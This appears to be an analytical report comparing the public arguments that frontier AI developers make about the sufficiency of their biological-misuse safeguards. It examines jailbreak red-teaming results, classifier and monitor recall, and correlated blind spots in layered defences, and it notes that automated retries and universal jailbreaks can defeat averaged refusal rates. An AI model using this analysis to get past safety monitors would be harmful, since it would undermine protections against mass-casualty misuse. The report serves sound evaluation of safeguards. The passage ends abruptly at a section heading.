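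OpenAI defends a weaker claim when it explains why its measures are sufficient. It acknowledges that someone may discover a previously unknown universal jailbreak after release. It considers this risk sufficiently minimized mainly because such jailbreaks will be hard to find, users who seek dangerous biological content may get banned, and it expects to find and fix publicly discovered jailbreaks through its bug bounty and rapid remediation programmes. These are reasons to think that harm is unlikely, but they do not show that users cannot cause it. The argument is similar to Anthropic's of May 2025.

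OpenAI's argument is also less specific than Anthropic's. Anthropic forecast the share of days on which a public universal jailbreak would be available and estimated how long repairs would often take. OpenAI does neither, even though its own framework suggests measuring the time to a patch. OpenAI also says little about private jailbreaks. Its remediation team looks for jailbreaks in live traffic, which could catch an attacker who keeps one secret, but the most dangerous jailbreaks are those the monitor has already missed.

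OpenAI lists four other remaining risks and gives a reason for accepting each:

- Experts disagree about what content is dangerous, so the policy may let some of it through. OpenAI thinks it is more likely to block too much than too little.
- Users might build up dangerous knowledge from small or harmless-looking questions. OpenAI considers this risk low because novices gained no significant uplift in one of its tests.
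- Dangerous information might appear briefly in the agent's visible working before the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI believes there would be too little usable detail to matter.
- The planned trusted access programme for vetted scientists might let in the wrong people or partners with weak security. OpenAI relies on its vetting and conditions of access.

The evidence on harmless-looking questions is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The test was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and none of the participants were biologists, so it provides no evidence about the expert pathway.

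### GPT-5 and access for developers

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI repeats the two pathways, the three claims and the sufficiency argument almost word for word. It summarizes the threat model and refers readers to the ChatGPT agent card for the rest. OpenAI also reuses the agent's monitor without testing it again. This reuse is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which it wrote expecting that most releases would need few new safeguards. Any gap in the first version of the argument therefore carries over to the GPT-5 version.

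OpenAI dropped the agent's visible working from its list of remaining risks and added a larger risk, access through its API (application programming interface), which lets developers build the model into their own products. GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through the API. OpenAI's enforcement claim depends on its ability to recognise a person who keeps probing for dangerous content, but a person who reaches the model through the API may be a developer's customer rather than OpenAI's.

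OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to requests to distinguish their users, but did not initially require it. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developer use the identifier, and might revoke access if the developer refused. OpenAI concedes that it can be hard to tell whether a developer or one of the developer's customers is behind a harmful request, but it left the enforcement claim unchanged.

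OpenAI also left the word "cannot" unchanged, although it disclosed in the same card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak, but argued that anyone developing it would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. That may be true, but it is an argument about enforcement. The jailbreak was still at least close to a counterexample to the robustness claim as the framework states it.

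### From "cannot" to "meaningful friction"

By September 2026, OpenAI was describing the purpose of its biological safeguards differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again begins its explanation of the safeguards with persistent probing and a multilayered defence. But where the 2025 cards then made the three claims, OpenAI now writes that it relies on refusals, blocks and bans "to create meaningful friction" in its generally available products.

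| Part of the argument | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (July and August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Novices with known threats; experts with known threats | At High, novices with known pathogens; at Critical, experts with new ones |
| Help an attacker needs | Persistent probing over weeks or months | Probably repeated, tailored troubleshooting across several steps |
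| What the safeguards achieve | Users "cannot cause severe harm" by the modelled pathways | "Meaningful friction" |
| Universal jailbreaks | Challenging to discover, but someone may find one after release | Some probably exist for any model of this type; finding one should take considerable time and effort |
| Verdict | The SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks | After a SAG recommendation, OpenAI's leaders determined that the safeguards are sufficient for public launch |

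The new wording is easier to defend because a company that expects some universal jailbreaks to exist cannot also claim that users are unable to get dangerous help. OpenAI is also more open about its uncertainty. In 2025 it said its lifecycle indicated that an attacker would need long access, while in 2026 it says it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated help.

OpenAI's claim of "meaningful friction" is modest, no stronger than Anthropic's "significant obstacles" and just as hard to measure. OpenAI does not say how much friction is enough. It still describes its standard as safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It has now used that standard to approve one release on the ground that users cannot cause severe harm and another on the ground that causing it will be difficult. Hardly any realistic safeguard would clearly fail a standard this flexible.

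The weaker claim does not mean that the safeguards are weaker. OpenAI now trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers and the checks of past conversations, so that they are less likely to fail in the same cases. This partly answers the objection that the 2025 safeguards shared a blind spot. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in the model's internal activity, a practice it began with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If those patterns suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.

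OpenAI's enforcement is now more graduated. It can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict the account's access to advanced biology, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of biological requests when OpenAI turns on a stricter setting for high-risk situations. The trusted access programme it was planning in 2025 now operates as Trusted Access for Biology Research, which gives vetted organisations some higher-risk help while keeping the monitoring in place. OpenAI can now make the framework's original claim about trust for those users.

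The threat model has become broader in some respects. The 2025 lifecycle followed a known respiratory virus, whereas OpenAI now uses three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It has shown the scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback but withholds them from the public because they could help attackers.

Experts working with known threats were OpenAI's second pathway in 2025, but they no longer have their own category. The three unpublished scenarios may include one for them, but the published description goes straight from novices with known pathogens to experts with new ones. This matters because OpenAI expects friction to work on people who need repeated troubleshooting, and experts with known threats probably need the least troubleshooting.

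OpenAI later extended the document to newer products. On 22 September it added an appendix on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on 29 September it added one on dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Biology and cybersecurity in the Astra card

OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology, and it explains its safeguards mainly in terms of cybersecurity. It says it designed Astra's protections around two main risk pathways, neither of which involves biology: a malicious user attacking well-defended computer systems, and the model causing cyber harm through an action nobody authorised. When describing its preparations for the release, OpenAI also cites the need for stronger protections against "cyber abuse and unauthorized actions".

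OpenAI also holds its cyber safeguards to a firmer standard than its biological ones. It writes that the cyber safeguards "must prevent" attackers from using Astra's critical abilities to develop new exploits for hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. It also publishes the catastrophes it has in mind, such as the disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into international financial systems. For biology, it describes its aim publicly only as "friction" and publishes no scenarios. OpenAI has a good reason to keep biological scenarios secret, but that does not explain why its stated aim should be weaker.

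The difference in capability levels explains part of it. OpenAI believes that Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but treats it as High in biology only as a precaution. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change that conclusion, even though Astra passed the warning level on three of its four tests for High capability. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI therefore still allows that its best model may not meaningfully help a novice, while Anthropic had already judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed Anthropic's comparable threshold. If OpenAI's doubt is justified, weak safeguards would do less damage.

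Above the High threshold, OpenAI still relies on the claim that its model lacks the relevant capability. It concludes that Astra is not Critical in biology because the model stayed below the warning level on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that threshold. These tests measure skills related to designing new biological agents, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. If an expert could not develop a new threat without that kind of help, a poor result is good evidence that the model cannot provide enough help to do so.

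But a model connected to laboratory equipment would also be Critical if it could make a biological threat without a human, and that threat can be an existing regulated agent, which nobody needs to design. The four tests therefore provide little evidence about this second route. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the key bottlenecks it wants to monitor, along with creative ideation, novel design, and help with laboratory work and operations.

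This inability claim matters more than the claim about friction. Under the April 2025 framework, if a model reached Critical in biology, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI has begun to prepare by developing four scenarios for that level and holding a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. The workshop also added to the list of safeguards OpenAI is considering.

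## What Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta claimed

Google DeepMind and xAI began relying on biological safeguards in August 2025, but they published much less of their reasoning than Anthropic and OpenAI did. In April 2026, Meta claimed a high refusal rate for its model Muse Spark.

### Google DeepMind's plan for safety cases

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The paper came out four months before the company needed such an argument. For misuse, a safety case can rest on either an inability claim or a sufficiency claim. To support a sufficiency claim, the company attacks its own safeguards, measures how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability, and argues from the result that the safeguards reduce the risk to "adequate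 levels".

In the plan, Shah and colleagues say that if the company's own red team fails to get past the safeguards, it would be naive to conclude that attackers will fail too, since an attacker may put in much more effort. To compensate, Shah and colleagues would give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser blocking thresholds. They would also separate the red team from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

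Google DeepMind's plan says that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to get at a capability, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". Even if the company followed the plan exactly, it would therefore still have to judge in the last step whether its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, "significant obstacles" and "meaningful friction", also describe difficulty without relating it to overall risk.

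### The claim for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind first had to claim that its safeguards were sufficient on 1 August 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". At the time, a model reached the first CBRN level if it could help someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass casualty event. Below each level is an alert threshold, and a model that reaches it may be getting close to the level itself.

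Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had reached the alert threshold and that the company could not rule out the critical level. Eight internal and seven external experts probed the model at its request and estimated that the model gave an attacker substantial uplift in some parts of the process, compared with searching the web.

Google DeepMind's sufficiency claim takes up part of one sentence. It had added mitigations that, "based on an internal safety case, address the risks we have identified". It lists five, but two of these, threat modelling and red-teaming, are ways to design and test protections. The three actual protections are:

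- "Model-level and system-level interventions", which stop the model from giving dangerous answers. Google DeepMind does not say what they are. AI Lab Watch noted that the company did not even specify that it uses classifiers to block bad outputs.
- Offline monitoring, in which an automated system flags possible misuse and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examine what it flags.
- Account enforcement, which can include disabling an account after a reviewer confirms "egregious" misuse.

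The company also mentions rate limits, without saying what they are.

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind assumes that an attacker would need many interactions with the model over a long time. But it uses this assumption to argue that its safeguards are more likely to detect the attempt.

That would follow if the monitors had an independent chance of catching each dangerous exchange. If they flagged a random 5% of such exchanges (an invented figure), they would have about a 92% chance of flagging at least one out of 50. But their misses are unlikely to be random, because a way of asking that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again. The argument therefore depends on how well the monitors do against people who are trying to evade them, and Google DeepMind published no results on this. It said that red teams continually test the safeguards, including against universal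 jailbreaks, and that it uses their feedback to make improvements. It did not say what the red teams found, how long they spent, or whether they had the advantages that Shah and colleagues recommended.

Google DeepMind says it withholds the details of its threat models "to prevent misuse", but that reason does not apply to most of what it leaves out. An attacker would learn very little, for example, from the number of hours testers needed to find a jailbreak. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the full safety case before launch, but the public saw only the case's conclusion.

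### Google DeepMind's return to an inability claim

By November 2025, Google DeepMind was again arguing that its best model was not capable enough to be dangerous. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. It also said the company's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not even reached the alert threshold.

On the public question sets that Google DeepMind reported, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on laboratory tasks, especially cloning, and about the same on virology troubleshooting. But Google DeepMind had changed the threshold in the meantime. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, replaced the version it had applied to Deep Think. The new CBRN level requires uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In a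 post about the update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures.

The new definition has the advantage of covering better-resourced attackers, and it focuses on expected harm, which is closer to what the public cares about than help with laboratory protocols. But it is harder to check, because Google DeepMind itself says its estimates of harm are highly uncertain for lack of historical data. The company also does not explain what its later analysis of Deep Think involved or which definition that analysis used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reassurance comes from new evidence and how much from the new wording. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 raised the same problem.

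In new tests, experts found that Gemini 3 Pro gave low- and medium-resourced attackers minimal uplift beyond what the web offers, mostly by saving time. Outside testers found that it might save time for technically trained users but was of little use to others and sometimes left them worse off.

Google DeepMind says its framework has explicit criteria for accepting risk, and the company accepted Gemini 3 Pro because the model reached none of the critical levels. That criterion concerns what the model can do, so the model would pass even if its safeguards were weak. The company kept biological safeguards in place as a precaution and described more clearly than in August what they should block. A response breaks the rules if it gives concrete help with an attack, but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook.

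Google DeepMind still published no red-teaming results for these safeguards. It wrote that external testing had "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and mitigating risk. But the external CBRN tests it describes measured the model's capabilities, so they are poor evidence that the safeguards work.

Google DeepMind repeated the inability claim in February 2026, in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). In November 2025, it had described Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN information as "accurate and occasionally actionable". It now called the new model's information "highly accurate and actionable", but judged that the model still lacked the novelty, or the complete and detailed instructions for critical stages, needed to reach the critical level. The model again stayed below the alert threshold. The company referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the safeguards.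 On its web page *Frontier safety*, Google DeepMind promises "full results" from its evaluations and mitigation plans in its safety reports, but in July 2026 the page listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

The public has almost no evidence about whether Google DeepMind's safeguards would work if the company is wrong about what its models can do. Anthropic published an argument for its safeguards that month, even though it was unsure whether its best models had passed the threshold.

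### xAI's claim for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its safety argument until 20 August. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it called the model's expert-level biology its "area of highest concern". On the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% on the web, roughly three times the expert average. xAI nevertheless believed that, with its mitigations, the model presented a low risk of malicious use.

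xAI planned to block help with the steps that matter most to an attacker. It filters for detailed information or substantial assistance on the critical steps listed in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which it published the same day. OpenAI also concentrates on critical steps but keeps its list secret. Because xAI named its steps publicly, outsiders can at least ask whether they are the right ones and whether the filters cover them. xAI kept this approach in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it published in December and which calls for "redundant layers of safeguards".

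Grok 4's layers of protection were safety training, a refusal policy in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation), and filters. AI Lab Watch objected that xAI had not explained what "filters" meant. xAI gives slightly more detail elsewhere in the model card, describing them as "model-based" input filters that reject certain classes of harmful request. A filter that checks only requests can miss a harmless-looking request that leads to a dangerous answer. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent, by contrast, also checked responses. xAI did not report how often its filters catch dangerous requests.

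xAI did set a numerical standard, which Anthropic and OpenAI had not done. It would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post that AI Lab Watch also carried, points out that xAI never said whether Grok 4 met this standard. It adds that meeting it would be little evidence of safety anyway.

The second criticism is largely right, because the standard limits how often the model answers without connecting that to the chance of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs 30 useful answers and each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success. The attacker would need 600 attempts on average. That is a serious obstacle if the company watches for people who keep asking dangerous questions, but a minor one if the attacker can automate the attempts and the company isn't watching. xAI does not list user monitoring or a system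 for banning users among Grok 4's protections.

### What a refusal rate can show

xAI's most prominent evidence is the share of harmful requests that Grok 4 answered, which was 0% by default and at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. To measure this, xAI wrote thousands of requests in six languages that showed clear intent to commit a wide range of crimes, then used another model to judge whether Grok 4 had refused.

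This is good evidence that Grok 4 refuses openly criminal requests like the ones xAI wrote. The test is useful for checking whether a new version has become worse. Keeping the questions private is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Google DeepMind hides some of its test prompts from its own model team for this reason.

The result is much weaker evidence about biological weapons. xAI did not report a separate rate for biology, and a high rate there might not show up in the overall rate. If 1% of the requests were about biological weapons and the model answered 40% of those, the overall rate would be 0.4%, which rounds to zero. The requests also made the user's criminal purpose clear, which a careful attacker would not do.

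The jailbreak rate has a similar weakness because it is an average. If xAI tried 100 jailbreaks and one always worked while the rest always failed, the average would be 1%, but an attacker would need only the one that worked. The success rate of the best attack that testers find is therefore more informative than the average.

Results for a later model, Grok 4.20, varied widely with the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, again reported a rate of 0% on the same private requests, rising to 1% or 2% with jailbreaks in the user's message. xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a tool built detailed scenarios to put pressure on the model. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios and in 32% of scenarios with an overridden system prompt. On AgentHarm, a public test of malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, it failed to refuse 30%, up from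 14% for Grok 4. None of these figures is specific to biology, so they do not show how often the model would help with a weapon, but they do show that a rate near zero on xAI's private set is a poor guide to how the model behaves under other conditions.

### The cards for later Grok models

xAI's later model cards add little to the biological argument. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, reported that xAI trained the model to refuse requests that would make CBRN weapons easier to develop. For Grok 4.20, xAI said its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge". This claim is more relevant than the general refusal rate, but xAI gives no number, and direct requests are the easiest kind to catch. xAI also had outside evaluators test an early version, with a focus on catastrophic risk, but did not report what they found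 about misuse.

The card also contains an apparent error that understates the model's biological ability. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than humans on a set of difficult cloning problems, but its own table lists 67% for the model and 60% for the human baseline. The error does not change the overall picture much, because xAI accepts that the model matches or beats humans on other biology tests.

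xAI's verdict on Grok 4.20 is that, with safeguards, it does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models". This depends on the earlier judgement that Grok 4 was low risk, which rested on the refusal rates and on filters of unreported strength. A relative standard also allows risk to build up, since each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without any release being significantly worse.

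These gaps partly reflect how xAI thinks about safety. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, describes a strategy that "focuses on individual model behaviors", such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. Measuring behaviours is useful, but a claim that safeguards are sufficient also has to explain how those behaviours affect an attacker's chance of success. The cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 do not specify how much time, skill or money an attacker would have. AI Lab Watch considered xAI's 2025 claims dubious, partly because Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent.

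### Meta's 98% refusal rate

Meta claimed that Muse Spark refused 98% of the requests in a test. The result is evidence of strength, one of the six parts of a sufficiency claim, and has the same limits as xAI's figures.

A 98% refusal rate means that the model answers 1 request in 50. How much this matters depends on whether those answers contain only textbook biology or help with the steps where attackers usually fail. The figure doesn't show that Muse Spark is less safe than Grok 4, which refused nearly everything in xAI's test, because a safer model can score lower on a harder set of questions. Before anyone could judge whether 98% is sufficient, Meta would also need to explain how the rate changes against a determined attacker and what rate would have stopped the release.

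*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents and policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that such documents have become the way companies answer to the public for their models, even when the evidence that matters most to the decision to release a model stays inside the company.

### What each developer disclosed

The table compares the developers' public biological claims from May 2025 onwards. For Meta, it covers only the refusal rate.

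| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Outline public, details withheld | Outline public, critical steps withheld | Type of attacker public, scenarios withheld | Critical steps public | – |
| Attacker assumptions | Dozens of queries over weeks or months | Persistent probing over weeks or months (2025) | Many interactions over a long period | None in the Grok 4 and 4.20 cards | – |
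| Safeguards | Described in some detail | Described in some detail | Named in general terms | Refusals and input filters, described briefly | – |
| Evidence of strength | Some test results | Some test results | Red-teaming mentioned, no results | Near-zero answer rates on a general set | 98% refusal rate |
| Risk tolerance | "Significant obstacles" (2025) | "Sufficiently minimize" | Model below the critical level (Gemini 3 Pro) | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | – |
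| Verdict | Risk "low" (August 2026) | Safeguards sufficient for launch | Mitigations "address the risks" (Deep Think); critical level not reached (later models) | "Low risk" (Grok 4); not significantly more than earlier models (Grok 4.20) | – |

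## The developers' own test results and what they show

Anthropic and OpenAI expect an attacker to need a model's help many times over weeks or months, so their tests are mostly meant to measure how hard it is to keep getting dangerous answers. The companies had people attack the safeguards, ran large batches of prompts through them, and checked how much novices gained from using the models. The results are hard to combine because the tests used different questions and often earlier versions of the safeguards.

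### Hours needed to find a jailbreak

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader compared the answers they obtained with a list of expected details and gave them feedback. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that this took each of them at least 33 hours, and 50 hours on average.

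The drop from 339 to four supports Anthropic's view that a jailbreak that works on one question often fails on the next. Even after getting seven answers, people needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A real attacker would also have no grader, and a novice might not recognise a wrong answer.

Still, four people did find a universal jailbreak, which others could then copy, and 33 hours is less than a normal working week.

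The result may not apply to Claude Opus 4. The challenge used earlier classifiers, and Anthropic warns that the released ones might be weaker because they are smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests. The challenge was about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological ones at launch. Anthropic had already found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and it expects attackers to adapt as they get used to classifiers.

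In an earlier study, Anthropic invited 405 testers, who together spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a protected model. None found a jailbreak that made it answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. That averages only about seven hours per invited tester, so many may have stopped too soon.

Anthropic also compared the content of successful jailbreaks with answers from a helpful-only model. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 70% as high for detail. Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better. It concedes that testers probably moved on once they had a passing score, so a patient attacker might get more detailed answers.

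OpenAI ran a comparable exercise on GPT-5, hiring 19 people with biology PhDs to attack the model through its API for ten days. They shared their discoveries in a group chat and reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained specific information of practical use in developing a weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked all three.

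These figures do not show that GPT-5 was harder to break than Anthropic's model. Anthropic measured how long it took to find one method that worked on all eight questions, while OpenAI counted every report and then judged how useful the content was. In a separate exercise, OpenAI's testers compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, and found GPT-5 safer 60% of the time. This is evidence that safety improved, but not that the safeguards are sufficient.

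Sixteen testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 for review. Of these 179, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it either fixed each of the 16 before release or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it does not say how many it fixed. It also does not report how many hours the testers spent, so readers cannot work out how much effort each success took.

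### What share of requests the safeguards blocked

Automated tests are cheaper than human red-teaming and can cover many more prompts. Anthropic first checked whether its classifiers recognised undisguised dangerous biology. It counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer. They blocked 64.6% of WMDP (a public question set that stands in for knowledge relevant to weapons), 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, and 100% of the material from an internal trial in which people planned an attack.

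Anthropic expected the first two scores to be below 100%. Neither question set includes the queries most directly related to Anthropic's threat model, because publishing those would be dangerous. A classifier that blocked every question would therefore block a lot of biology that Anthropic does not want to block. But Anthropic does not say what share of the questions the classifier should block, so 64.6% is not evidence of success either. The 100% score is more relevant, but it comes from a single planning exercise, and Anthropic does not say how many prompts the exercise included.

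Next, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions using known jailbreak techniques to produce 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7%, so about 30 got through. As with xAI's jailbreak rate, the average does not rule out one disguise that worked on all 25 questions, and Anthropic does not say how the failures were distributed.

Anthropic's last automated test compared its newer classifiers with an older system that had gone through thousands of hours of human red-teaming without anyone identifying a universal jailbreak. Anthropic took attacks from a bug bounty on an early version of its safeguards and kept those that had drawn out at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The older system blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%.

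This partly answers the worry that the released classifiers were weaker than the ones people had attacked. But the attackers had written these prompts for an early version and had no chance to adapt them to the new one.

OpenAI tested the layers of ChatGPT agent's defence separately. To test refusal training, it measured how often the model gave a safe answer without help from the monitor. The model did so on 87.9% of the prompts that OpenAI's PhD testers had written to break it, and on 96.9% of difficult prompts resembling real traffic. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High in biology, scored 77.9% and 90.5%. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 did better than ChatGPT agent on the first set, at 92.1%, and slightly worse on the second, at 95.7%.

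OpenAI reported recall (the share of relevant content that a filter catches) and precision (the share of flagged content that is relevant) for the two-tier monitor.

| Layer | What it looks for | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Any content about biology | A sample representing ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases, labelled by biologists | 0.838 | 0.647 |

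OpenAI set the topic filter to catch at least 95% of biology content, so its recall of 0.960 mostly reflects that choice. The monitor missed about one in six dangerous items in a set chosen to be hard. About a third of what it flagged was not dangerous by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more dangerous items.

### What the layers would achieve together

An attacker has to get past all of these layers. Suppose, as a simplification, that they fail independently of one another. The model gives an unsafe answer to 12.1% of hard prompts (1 − 0.879). The monitor sees only what the topic filter passes on, so together they catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80.4%, and miss 19.6%. The chance that a hard prompt gets an unsafe answer through to the user is then:

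0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

An attacker who sends 40 such prompts has about a 62% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − (1 − 0.024)^40). The chance of getting unsafe answers to all 40 is effectively zero (0.024^40). If the attacker can keep retrying, each answer takes about 42 attempts on average, or about 1,700 attempts for all 40. Each failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account and ban it.

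If the layers failed independently, these safeguards would be a serious obstacle to a long project but a poor defence against an attacker who needs only one answer.

A universal jailbreak keeps working from one question to the next, so the chances of success on each question are no longer independent. The chance of getting all 40 answers could then be close to 100%, and the published averages do not rule this out.

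Layers can also fail together without a universal jailbreak. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitoring system caught 87.7% of dangerous biology when checking prompts, 89.7% when checking the model's answers, and 94.8% overall. The overall figure is the highest, so an exchange presumably counts as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss only about 1.3% of cases (0.123 × 0.103), but the actual figure was 5.2%, about four times as many.

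Two checks by the same monitoring system are more likely to share blind spots than a monitor and the model's refusal training, especially since OpenAI now trains the monitor and the refusals separately. Based on the 2025 figures for ChatGPT agent, the share of prompts that get past both safeguards could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor catches every prompt that gets past the refusals, to 12.1%, if it misses all of them.

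Even the correct combined figure for these tests would not measure the remaining risk, because no real attacker sends the mixture of prompts they used. The 0.879 comes from prompts written by expert attackers, the 0.960 from ordinary traffic, and the 0.838 from examples chosen partly because an earlier monitor had failed on them. The hard examples may make the monitor look worse than it would be on plain requests, while a new kind of attack might get past it more often than any of them. An answer that breaks OpenAI's rules may also be useless to a novice. To estimate risk from leakage, OpenAI would need to know how many people are trying, how many answers they need, and how likely they are to succeed with those answers.

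### Whether novices gained anything

Studies with human participants come closer to measuring risk because they test whether the answers help people. Anthropic gave 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. It split them into three groups of eight. One had only the internet, one had a helpful-only model, and one had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans.

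The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbroken model did about as well as the group with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had seriously damaged the model's usefulness.

The trial's stronger finding is that the jailbreak recovered little of the benefit of the unprotected, helpful-only model, which was large enough to show up even in such a small trial. The evidence that the jailbroken model gave no help at all is much weaker. With eight people in each group, a difference must be about 1.5 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference of one standard deviation would put the average user of the jailbroken model ahead of 84% of the internet group, and the test would still miss it more than half the time.

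The jailbreak group also had three days to finish, while the others had two. The extra time should have helped, which makes the lack of a difference more convincing. But Anthropic added the third day because participants initially had technical trouble reaching the models and the jailbreak tool, which may have held them back. Anthropic confirmed that they could use the tool to get answers about virology, but it is hard to know whether the extra time or the technical trouble had the larger effect.

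OpenAI tested whether novices could get help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on and without a ready-made jailbreak. It started with experienced red-teamers with no background in biosafety, then used contractors from other scientific and technical fields. Each person took two one-hour quizzes on making a biological weapon, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with the agent available.

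| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin (a plant toxin) | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which it calls large, and the results make an effect of that size unlikely. The test is more sensitive than Anthropic's, and OpenAI deserves credit for stating in advance the effect size it was looking for. But a smaller effect remains possible. If the groups are treated as separate, the margins of error on the abrin quiz allow for a gain of nearly 15 points.

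The design also fits OpenAI's threat model poorly, because participants had an hour with the agent instead of weeks or months. The study is therefore better evidence that casual users gain little from the agent than that persistent users gain little.

### Repairing a jailbreak and banning the user

Both companies also rely on responding quickly when the safeguards fail. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It had language models write variations on attacks from the first half, trained a classifier on the results, and tried it on the second half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

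Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though Anthropic said deploying it could take days. The update also made the classifier block harmless material more often. On one set of advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reduce them by training on more examples of harmless biology.

The test shows that Anthropic can quickly block attacks similar to ones it has already seen. Splitting the prompts by date was sensible because the classifier had to handle attacks that came later. But the people who wrote those later attacks were not responding to the repaired classifier, as real attackers would. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its actual repairs had taken longer than it hoped, so retraining is evidently not what slows them down.

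OpenAI tested its ability to ban attackers by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement system. The system queued everyone who was actively red-teaming in that period for human review, and staff banned them all. The result is encouraging, but red-teamers are unusually easy to spot, since they spend their time trying to get forbidden answers and have little reason to hide it. Someone with a working jailbreak might trigger far fewer alarms. OpenAI does not report how many accounts the test covered or how many innocent users the same system would have flagged.

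### The 2026 figures

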